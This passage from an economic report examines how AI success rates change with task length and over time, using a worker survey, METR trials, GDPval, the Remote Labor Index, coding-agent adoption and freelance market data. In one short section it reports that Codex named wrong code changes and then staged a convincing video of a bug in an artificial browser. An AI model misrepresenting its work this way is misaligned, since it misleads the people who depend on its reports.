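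Mertens and colleagues count a score of 7 or more as success. This is a low standard for quality, but any answer that needs editing fails. They discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected for failed attention checks, implausible time estimates and similar problems.

### Success falls slowly with task length

The models succeeded on 60% of task instances. They matched an average worker or better on 49.7% and were superior on 27%. Each participant also estimated how long a person would need for the task, and the researchers fitted the same kind of curve that METR uses:

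log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

A task ten times as long therefore has a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. The survey's curve for the best models of each period is higher but almost as flat. METR's curve for GPT-5, from the same month as the survey's newest models, is much steeper:

| Time a person needs | Survey, all 41 models | Survey, best models in August 2025 | METR's tasks, GPT-5 |
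|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 77% | 89% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 71% | 56% |
| 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) | 55% | 64% | 17% |

Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length. Models with more than 100 billion parameters also beat smaller ones, but their lead in log-odds shrank by about 40% between ten-minute and 1,000-minute tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that models may need extra training to combine short pieces of work into long ones.

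The results differ more between kinds of work than between short and long tasks. O*NET groups occupations into job families, and the success rates for seven of the 22 families were:

| Job family | Success rate | Average time for a person | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | not distinguishable from 0 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | −0.18 |
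| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | −0.39 |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 12.1 hours | not distinguishable from 0 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | not distinguishable from 0 |

Construction tasks took people slightly longer than legal tasks, yet models succeeded on them far more often. The construction tasks were the written parts of the work, since the survey left out purely physical activity. The gap between legal work and repair work is 0.81 in log-odds, or about two years of progress at the pace the survey measured. The overall success rate of 60% is therefore too high for legal work and too low for repair work.

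### The pace of improvement and the 2030 projection

On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. In the fitted statistical model, their log-odds of success rise by 0.411 a year at every task length, so going from 10% to 90% success would take about 10.7 years. METR's data for GPT-5 gave 2.6 years for the same increase.

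The survey can also make progress look faster than METR's data does. The task length at which the best models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months in the survey, compared with roughly four months in METR's recent data. This is largely because success in the survey hardly depends on task length, so a small rise in success lets a model reach the same rate on much longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues point this out and prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

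For someone who needs 80% success, the longest feasible task stayed below about five minutes throughout the period. For someone who needs 60%, it was an hour and a half by early 2024. Extending the same trend to 2030, the researchers expect the best models to succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based tasks, depending on task length. The range is 85% to 96% for average-worker quality and 78% to 91% for superior quality. They regard these figures as an upper bound, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the past rate.

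A forecast for a success rate turns into very different dates for different users. If the trend continued, the best models would reach the following success rates on 90-minute tasks:

| Required success rate | Date on the fitted trend |
|---|---|
| 80% | late 2026 |
| 90% | late 2028 |
| 95% | mid-2030 |
| 99% | mid-2034 |

These dates depend on the top end of the curve, where the survey has few observations. Fitting a curve of a different shape to the data gave similar projections for 2030. But the newest model in the survey dates from August 2025, so the data can't show whether the trend held after that.

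### The argument against sudden automation

Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to go from doing a narrow set of tasks badly to outperforming workers on them within a single year. In MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* (2026), Mertens compares AI's progress to water at a beach. The survey suggests that the water is rising around everyone, rather than crashing in a wave that knocks over a few people without warning.

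The researchers conclude that workers, companies and governments have several years to prepare, but that workers will find it hard to protect themselves by moving to text-based tasks that AI currently does worse, because AI is improving at those too.

Their main evidence is the flat curve, which appears in the survey as a whole, for most individual models and within the job families. In their account, long chains of steps that a single error can ruin would produce a steep curve. The survey is good evidence against steep curves of this kind for short written answers. Whether it is also evidence against other kinds of sudden change depends on how closely task length is related to difficulty.

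### Why METR's curve is steeper

Mertens and colleagues give METR's slope as −1.08, four times as steep as their own −0.27. The comparison depends on the units, because a slope per tenfold increase in task length is 2.3 times as large as the same slope per unit of the natural logarithm. A slope of −1.08 per tenfold increase looks shallow for a single model. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, which implies slopes of about −1.8 to −2.3 per tenfold increase. With a slope of −1.08, the 50% horizon would be 19 times as long as the 80% horizon.

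The −1.08 slope may be on the natural-logarithm scale, which would make it about −2.5 per tenfold increase. It may instead come from fitting one curve to all of METR's models at once, which would flatten the slope because the models' horizons differ so widely. In either case, the gap between the survey and METR's results for a single model is probably larger than fourfold.

The researchers tested several possible explanations for the gap between the two curves. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds that models almost always pass, which might make its curve steeper, but removing the shortest tasks changed the slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Pooling 41 models might have flattened the survey's curve, but few individual models had steeper curves.

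They also considered errors in the time estimates, which make success appear to depend less on task length than it does. In a simulation, participants' estimates had to be off by a median factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into the one the researchers found, and they consider errors that large implausible. But the simulation treated the reported times as exact and added errors to them, although those times already contained any errors the participants made.

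The reported times vary widely, with a tenth at half an hour or less and a tenth at 25 hours or more. Error would explain the whole gap if it made up three quarters of the variance in the logarithms of these times. The median error would then be a factor of about 2.4, which seems unlikely from people who know the job. A median error of a factor of two is easier to believe when someone judges a task from 150 words, and it would imply a true slope of about −0.5. Errors in the time estimates could therefore account for part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

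Mertens and colleagues favour the explanation that the tasks differ. METR's tasks often have one correct result, such as finding a subtle bug. A plan for a training session can succeed in many ways, and a weak paragraph may not ruin it.

### What a flat average can hide

The average success rates of the best models in the survey rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. That rise could come from small gains on every task or from a few tasks that models went from always failing to always passing.

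The data can't easily distinguish these cases, because only five models answered each task instance, once each, and one person rated all five answers. So no single task has a success curve over time. The results by job family don't clearly distinguish them either. The legal family has 600 ratings, or about 120 task instances, spread over 41 models and more than two years of releases. A sudden improvement in drafting one kind of contract would affect only a few of those ratings.

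Task length explains very little about whether any one answer succeeds. When the researchers sorted the tasks into ten groups by length, length accounted for 91% of the variation in the groups' average success. With 100 smaller groups, the figure was 37%. For individual ratings, a similar measure of fit, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.005. The remaining variation might come from large, stable differences in difficulty between tasks, in which case success on a single task could change abruptly. But luck or disagreement between raters would produce the same weak fit.

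The two possibilities imply very different speeds of improvement on a single task. If all tasks were equally hard for models, each would take the full 10.7 years to go from 10% to 90% success. If task difficulty varied as much relative to the luck on each attempt as it seems to in METR's tasks, a typical task would take about three and a half years. If every task switched from failure to success all at once, each change would take a single release.

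Rater mistakes also flatten the curves. Suppose the true success rate on a task rises from 10% to 90%, but raters misjudge one answer in five. The measured rate then rises only from 26% to 74%, and more than half of the gain in log-odds disappears. Mertens and colleagues expect noise in the ratings to do little harm to their estimates. In support, participants who failed one attention check produced almost the same slope as those who failed none (−0.272 and −0.267), and those whose job experience the team could verify gave similar ratings. However, attentive and experienced raters can still miss an error in a plausible answer, especially without a correct answer to compare it with.

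To track single tasks, researchers would need to run the same task instances several times on each successive model from one developer and have more than one worker rate every answer.

### A week of work in 700 words

The longest task instances show another reason the curve might be flat. In one week-long instance, a training specialist at a manufacturer has to design a nine-month programme for future managers. The budget is $150,000, staff work three shifts at two sites, and there is a union. The specialist has to produce selection criteria, a curriculum, a measurement plan and a plan for managing risks.

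A person might well need a week to do this properly, by talking to managers and checking costs. The model only had to produce a 700-word outline, which a person could perhaps write in an afternoon. If a rater accepts the outline, it still counts in the study as success on a week-long task. If this is common among long tasks, their measured success is too high for tasks of that length.

The researchers also note that the word limit may have hurt models on tasks that need long answers, which would make the curve steeper. They add that 84% of the answers were under 600 words anyway. But the models knew about the limit when they wrote, so a 500-word answer doesn't show that the task needed only 500 words.

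Requiring each instance to be self-contained also removes some of the difficulty of real work. A specialist would normally have to find out the budget and learn that the union must agree. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their survey leaves out work with files and software, and repeated exchanges with other people. They add that companies may find it costly to give a model the information that the survey supplied. GPT-5 wrote the instances, helped to check that a text-only model could complete them, and was one of the 41 models in the study. Participants could reject an unrealistic instance, but they wouldn't necessarily notice if the instances favoured work that suits text-only models.

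### GDPval: whole documents from 44 occupations

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval compares models' work on professional assignments with what experts produced. The assignments are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models' performance improved roughly linearly over time and was approaching that of the experts. Models also did better with more context, more reasoning effort or better supporting software.

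The steady rise is an average over all 44 occupations, so it could still hide sudden changes in some of them.

OpenAI has since made the assignments longer. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes an internal second version of GDPval that tests complex workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, announced in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. On a legal test in which a document must meet every requirement, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled the pass rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two comparisons use different baseline models and both come from OpenAI, so they don't show that legal work improved faster than the rest. But a law firm choosing between the two companies' models would find a far larger difference than the six-point gain on GDPval might suggest.

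### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger unit of work, a whole project that a client paid for. Its 240 projects come from samples of past work bought from freelancers, and include architectural drawings, animated videos, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each project comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work.

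Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. The AI's work passes if a majority think that it meets the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best system, the agent Manus, passed 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 passed 1.7%. At about the same time, the best models in the worker survey were producing acceptable answers to around 70% of 90-minute tasks.

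The stricter standard can't explain the whole difference, since even the survey's "superior" rating went to 27% of answers across all its models. The kind of work also matters a great deal. The AI agents' few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and web-based data charts. Evaluators found 45.6% of AI deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% included corrupt files. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Many failures happened because the agents couldn't check their own work, particularly when that meant looking at a building from several angles or playing a game.

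Mazeika and colleagues also asked evaluators which of two AI deliverables was closer to acceptable, and converted the answers into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, with the human standard set at 1,000. The 98-point gap means Manus would win about 64% of direct comparisons. Manus passed six projects and Gemini two. Newer models generally had higher Elo ratings, so the researchers could see steady progress while the automation rate stayed close to zero, just as counting wrong digits shows progress on sums that a model still gets wrong.

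The automation rate then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026), from the research organisation that runs the benchmark with the data company Scale AI, reports scores for three newer models. Together with earlier results from Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a public ranking, they give this sequence:

| System | Automation rate | Projects passed out of 240 |
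|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts Fable 5's result eight months after the launch. The log-odds rose by 2.0 over that period, about seven times as fast as in the worker survey. If the faster pace continued, the success rate would go from 10% to 90% in about a year and a half.

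But part of the gain came from a better setup. For the three newest models, the Center for AI Safety provided more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent that criticises the work until it accepts the result or the budget is spent. The budget rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in the same kind of setup, and the log-odds of success still rose by 0.73 between them, or nearly two years' progress at the survey's pace. With 240 projects, sampling error alone could shift Fable 5's score by about five points either way.

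### Flat across lengths and fast over time

The Center for AI Safety also compared the automation rate with the time each project had taken the professional. The rate was flat or slightly higher for longer projects, so METR's method of estimating a time horizon didn't fit. The models couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but in minutes they finished some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours.

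This matches the worker survey on task length but not on speed. In the worker survey's model, the slope describes how success differs between short and long tasks at one time, and a separate yearly gain of 0.411 describes how success changes over time. A benchmark can have a slope near zero and still improve quickly if length has little to do with what makes its tasks hard. The flat slope in Mertens and colleagues' data is therefore weak evidence for gradual automation. Their yearly gain is better evidence, but it applies to short, self-contained written answers.

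AI work on freelance projects can also improve for a long time before a client would accept it. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different stone and delivered as a 3D model and realistic images. Fable 5's ring was much better than those from earlier models, but the setting that holds the stone still looked unprofessional. In another project, successive models drew increasingly accurate floor plans from the client's scan and measurements. But GPT-5.5's attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom came from an image generator and did not show its 3D model, which was malformed. None of Fable 5's work on the three projects that the organisation displays would have passed as finished.

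The grading method can also exaggerate a jump. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it so that its pass rate for four earlier models matched the human figure of 3.3%. On newer models it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An automated judge could therefore track a trend fairly well but be badly wrong about when the work becomes good enough.

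The human judgements behind the index may also be less certain than they look. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time at launch. But nearly every project failed, so two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as AI work gets more complex.

### Better work that still isn't finished

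Even benchmarks made of complete projects leave out much of a job. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires talking with the client or working with a team, and Mazeika and colleagues accept that a system scoring 100% might still do worse than people at such work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index, GDPval and a third benchmark for Epoch AI. They expect higher scores to go with more practical usefulness, but think the tasks are too clearly defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole digital job.

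Epoch AI instead tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models had to gather context and use tools, and the researchers judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% on the marking scheme. Hong later tested six models, including the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the employee standard.

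## Field evidence: programmers and freelancers before and after a change

Benchmark scores and worker ratings measure what a model can do in tests. To find out when people start to hand over their own work, researchers need records of that work from before and after a change in AI. Such records exist for programmers and freelancers. Around December 2025, many programmers reported that coding agents, which edit files and run programs on their own, had suddenly started to work. Three years earlier, freelancers on an online platform gained or lost jobs after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

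### Programmers' accounts of December 2025

The best-known account comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI and Tesla. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI agents "just don't work". In November he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left the rest to agents, but in December agents wrote about 80%, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. On 26 February 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who collects such accounts on his weblog, reposted Karpathy's summary that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

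Karpathy's example was a dashboard for analysing video. He described it in plain English, and an agent built it in 30 minutes, solving the problems that came up. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he said the same work would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

Karpathy's reversal is a little less complete than it looks, because his two statements are about different uses of agents. In October, he was talking about agents as general assistants, which in his view had no working memory and couldn't reliably operate a computer. By early 2026 he was talking about agents that write code while an expert supervises. He still advised people whose code matters to watch the agents "like a hawk", because they built on wrong assumptions and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. An agent can be much less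 capable and still be useful to someone who can spot such mistakes.

Others gave similar dates. LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026) quotes the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, who called the model releases of November and December "the tipping point". *November Inflection* quotes Adam Tornhill, a programmer for almost four decades, who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 without realising it.

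Some programmers describe a slower change. The blog post *An AI Odyssey, Part 4* reports two improvements, one in the summer of 2025 and one in December and January. Its writer estimates that agents helped with 20% of his coding in August and about 60% by early 2026. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's agent Codex in mid-2025 to find the change that introduced a bug. Codex named several wrong changes, then made a convincing video of the bug in an artificial browser set up to show it. Luu still used agents more and more, and was using them heavily by late that year.

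These accounts can't show how common either experience was. Willison labels his examples "November 2025 inflection", and a collection with that name will tend to attract people who noticed an inflection.

### A steady index and a sudden change of habit

Epoch AI's index shows no comparable break. Its best score rose from 150.5 on 7 October 2025 to 155.9 on 5 February 2026, a pace of about 16 points a year, close to the usual 14.

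An index can rise steadily while one person's habits change suddenly. METR's results for GPT-5 suggested that success on a typical single task takes about ten months to rise from 10% to 90%. At that pace, four months would raise the success rate on a task from 50% to 85%. A programmer could reasonably refuse to delegate that task in October and delegate it every time in February.

Ordinary progress explains the size of Karpathy's switch less well. Suppose he gives an agent every piece of work below a certain difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. To go from 20% of the work to 80%, the agent's capability has to rise by 1.7 standard deviations of difficulty. If it rose no more than the index did in those four months, which is 5.4 points, the difficulty of his work has a standard deviation of about 3 points. The difficulty of ARC-AGI puzzles has a standard deviation of about 8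 points on the same scale, if each puzzle flips from failure to success.

So either Karpathy's coding work is unusually uniform in difficulty, or most of it depended on the same missing ability, or something other than the models changed. He favours the second explanation and thinks the agents crossed a "threshold of coherence", meaning that they could stay on track through long jobs. On this explanation, many tasks became doable at the same time because they all needed that ability.

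### Four explanations for the switch

The timing of the model releases supports Karpathy's explanation. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within weeks. *November Inflection* also quotes Willison's view that the models improved incrementally until they crossed an invisible line, after which they could solve much harder coding problems.

The software around the model may have mattered as much. Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* notes that the jump in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seemed to come weeks after the new model was added, and suggests that a small product change might be responsible. Such a change can have a large effect. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. But *An AI Odyssey, Part 4* reports an improvement in the same weeks with Codex rather than Claude Code, so a change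 to Claude Code can't be the whole explanation.

The Christmas holiday is a third possible explanation. *November Inflection* points out that it gave people who had been too busy at work a couple of weeks to experiment. Someone who had last tried an agent nine months earlier would have seen about ten index points of progress all at once, and could easily have mistaken it for a recent jump.

Finally, people may have repeated what an influential researcher told them. Karpathy probably persuaded many programmers to try agents, but he didn't start the story. LeadDev published its article on 9 January 2026, before he described his own switch.

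These explanations could all be true, and we can't tell them apart from personal accounts. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of public projects on GitHub, found that the use of agents grew rapidly from March 2025, so it didn't begin in December. If the agents did cross a threshold of usefulness, the change should also appear in programmers' measured output.

### Trials that time programmers with and without AI

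In two randomised trials by METR, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they meant to do anyway. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task, and they recorded how long each one took. Because of the draw, the two groups of tasks differ, on average, only in whether AI was allowed.

The first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI was speeding them up, and on average they overestimated its effect on their time by 40 percentage points.

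The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both results are compatible with no effect.

METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each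 task had taken.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine and a half hours and the other two to one hour, saving 22 of the 100 hours. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up most from the trial, the measured saving is only 5%. The missing tasks are the ones where AI has become most useful, so this design is weakest at detecting the kind of change that Karpathy describes. METR's estimates also pool results from the whole trial, so they can't show a jump in any one month.

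The effect varied even among the tasks that developers submitted. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much more value they produced with AI and how much faster they worked. Someone who uses AI to build a dashboard that nobody needed has gained speed but little value. The median respondent reported producing 2 times as much value with AI as without it in March 2026, and recalled producing 1.3 times as much in March 2025. The median reported gain in speed was threefold.

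These answers are weak evidence about December, because they cover only two dates a year apart, too few to tell a sudden jump from a steady rise. They may also be too high. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR examined seven respondents who claimed a gain of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could check the public work of two and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

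### A company that asked for twice as many pull requests

Using a company's own records avoids the problem of developers withholding tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard its results as an upper bound on what a typical company would see.

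The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

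Output barely changed on the date of the mandate. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising as the developer used it more. In the researchers' preferred model, the gain at April 2026 levels of use was 46%, and the initial jump accounted for a little under a third of that gain on a logarithmic scale. In a separate estimate, developers who had used AI for nine months produced about twice as much as before.

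The size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of 14% and 18%. Neither figure is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The apparent growth in gains as AI use accumulates might also partly reflect reverse causation, because people who write more code accumulate more AI-written code.

Averaging could hide jumps in this study too. Developers started using AI in different months, so the company's total output could rise gradually even if each person's output jumped. He and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data, in which the jumps are clear when the chart measures time from each developer's first use but look like a gradual rise when it measures time from the mandate. In the real data, though, most of each developer's gain was also gradual.

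Use of AI rose much more steeply than output. Average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The share of pull requests that the company labelled AI-authored went from almost none to about 90%, rising fastest after the release of Opus 4.5. The company's developers therefore seem to have changed their habits around the same time as Karpathy.

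He and colleagues tried to find out whether output also jumped with each new model. They estimated the effects of three releases: Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. As a check, they added an imaginary release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The estimates evidently reflected the general growth in AI use. The company's logs don't record which model each developer used, so the study couldn't answer the question.

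Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (the stores that hold each project's code) created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be chance. A programmer with a new project and a colleague who maintains a ten-year-old system could therefore disagree about whether agents had started to work, and both could be right about their own tasks.

The extra pull requests don't seem to have been padding. The median size grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features grew faster than routine maintenance. But the standard for accepting code also changed. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap. The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, but this is a crude measure of quality because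 a fault can go unnoticed for a long time.

### More code than finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool. It compares three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and the most recent agents, which work alone until they finish a task.

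Almost any current developer might be using AI privately, so a present-day control group wouldn't be reliable. The researchers instead matched each new user of a tool with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks. They also checked that the method found no false effects for coding tools that don't use AI. Other changes on GitHub between the two years could still have affected the comparison.

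The output of developers who had adopted all three generations, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been, was:

| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

AI's effect looks very large when measured by lines of code but moderate when measured by releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes. In the four app marketplaces they also studied, the number of new apps had risen, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

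Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%. Adding the second generation of tools brought the total gain to 140%, and adding the third brought it to 180%. The effects also reportedly follow the timing of major model launches, which is the best sign in these studies that new models change output and not only habits. But commits rose much more than releases. For someone who needs finished software, AI became only modestly more useful over a period in which the writing of code changed almost completely.

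### Translators and web developers after ChatGPT

The freelance data cover people whose clients can replace them quickly. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) uses the work histories of freelancers on a large online platform from May 2022 to October 2023. It leaves out November and December 2022 to avoid the effects of the holidays and any anticipation of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November. The platform allowed freelancers to use ChatGPT.

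Qiao and colleagues compared translators and web developers with construction designers, whose work they expected ChatGPT to affect little. They paired each translator or web developer with a construction designer who had similar experience, pay, ratings and number of past jobs, then compared how their work changed after ChatGPT's release. Relative to the change among construction designers, the number of jobs translators accepted fell by 9.0%, and the number web developers accepted rose by 6.4%. Translators' earnings fell by 29.7%, and web developers' earnings rose by 66.5%.

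The earnings figures call for some caution because, in the full samples, freelancers in both occupations had no job in about four months out of five. The researchers used the logarithm of earnings, and zero has no logarithm, so they presumably added a constant first. If they added 1, a worker who goes from earning nothing in a month to earning $500 gains 6.2 on the logarithmic scale. A drop of six percentage points in the chance of having any job in a given month would then be enough to produce the estimated effect on translators, even if pay per job stayed the same. The share of accepted jobs in the translators' main field, which counts as zero in an idle month, did fall by 5.7 points.

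Using a comparison group built differently gave smaller effects on the number of jobs, a 5.4% loss for translators and a 3.9% gain for web developers. The directions of the effects therefore look more reliable than their sizes.

Translators lost some work at once and more over time. They accepted about 7% fewer jobs than expected in January 2023 and about 13% fewer in September. Qiao and colleagues suggest that clients needed time to judge whether ChatGPT could replace a translator. The gain for web developers was more stable, perhaps because they could use the tool without waiting for their clients to decide.

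Few individual translators may have had a loss close to the 9% average. A translator whose only client stops buying translations loses all their work within a week, while one who translates legal documents may notice no change. The average over thousands of freelancers changes smoothly for the same reason as the average over thousands of tasks.

### How better AI can help workers and then hurt them

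Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast with Cournot competition, a standard economic model in which several sellers each choose how much to sell and the price depends on the total. Suppose n freelancers offer the same service, and AI can do a share a of the tasks in a typical job. AI lowers each freelancer's cost of doing a job from c to (1 − a)c. It also lowers the market potential, S(a), because some clients use AI instead of hiring freelancers. The price of a job is S(a) − bQ, where Q is the total number of jobs the freelancers do and b measures how fast the price falls as Q rises.

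When every freelancer chooses the most profitable number of jobs, each one does

jobs per freelancer = (S(a) − (1 − a)c) / (b(n + 1))

and the profit is b times the square of that number. Better AI therefore helps freelancers as long as it reduces their costs faster than it reduces the market potential. The model assumes that clients leave slowly at first and then faster, as word spreads and specialised software appears. At some value of a, which Qiao and colleagues call the inflection point, the two effects are equal. Beyond it, each improvement in AI leaves freelancers with less work and less profit.

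Suppose there are nine freelancers, b is 1, the cost of a job without AI is 60, and the market potential is 100 − 80a². The results are:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Cost per job | Market potential | Jobs per freelancer | Profit per freelancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 100 | 4 | 16 |
| 25% | 45 | 95 | 5 | 25 |
| 50% | 30 | 80 | 5 | 25 |
| 75% | 15 | 55 | 4 | 16 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 2 | 4 |

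The turning point is at 37.5%. A freelancer's work would increase as AI's share of the tasks rises from zero to a quarter, be the same at half as at a quarter, and fall by three fifths as the share rises from half to all. The change in the model is gradual, despite the name "inflection point". The curve is flat around its peak, so a small improvement in AI just past the turning point hardly changes the amount of work. Freelancers would experience an abrupt change only if AI made a large step or many clients left at the same time.

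The model is also simplified in that all freelancers are equally skilled, their number never changes, and cheaper work doesn't attract new clients beyond what the price formula allows. In the platform's data, however, experienced translators seemed more likely than less experienced ones to leave the market after ChatGPT's release.

### Eleven more markets, and GPT-4

The model predicts that once AI has passed an occupation's turning point, further improvement won't start to help its workers. Qiao and colleagues tested this on eleven more occupations from the same platform, treating OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 as a second step in capability.

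After ChatGPT's release, professional writers and language tutors and interpreters lost work, as translators already had, while the other nine occupations gained work. The table shows the change in jobs per worker after each release in nine of the 13 markets. An asterisk marks an estimate that isn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Occupation | After ChatGPT | Further change after GPT-4 |
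|---|---|---|
| Translation | −7.1% | −2.5%* |
| Professional writing | −4.4% | −4.2% |
| Language tutoring and interpretation | −3.6%* | −4.3%* |
| Information security | +11.2% | −6.2%* |
| Financial planning | +10.5% | −3.1%* |
| Community management | +11.6% | −2.3%* |
| Corporate and contract law | +13.4% | −0.5%* |
| Web development | +6.3% | +0.1%* |
| Photography | +14.9% | +9.9% |

As the model predicts, no occupation went from losing work to gaining it. But only three occupations lost work after ChatGPT, so only those three could have contradicted the prediction. If GPT-4 had raised or lowered work in each of them at random, there would have been a one-in-eight chance that all three lost work again.

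Qiao and colleagues interpret the four occupations from information security to law as cases in which AI passed the turning point with GPT-4. But none of these four reversals is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the one for contract law is almost exactly zero. Workers in all four occupations still had more jobs than before ChatGPT, relative to construction designers. These results are consistent with a turning point between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 but don't establish one.

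Photography shows the largest total gain of all the markets, even though a chatbot that writes text can't take photographs. A slump in construction design after 2022 would explain this, because it would make every other occupation look better by comparison. Web developers would then have gained less from ChatGPT than the study suggests, and translators would have lost more.

The total number of completed writing jobs on the platform fell by 24% relative to construction design, about three times the average loss per writer. This seems consistent with some writers leaving and the others keeping most of their work.

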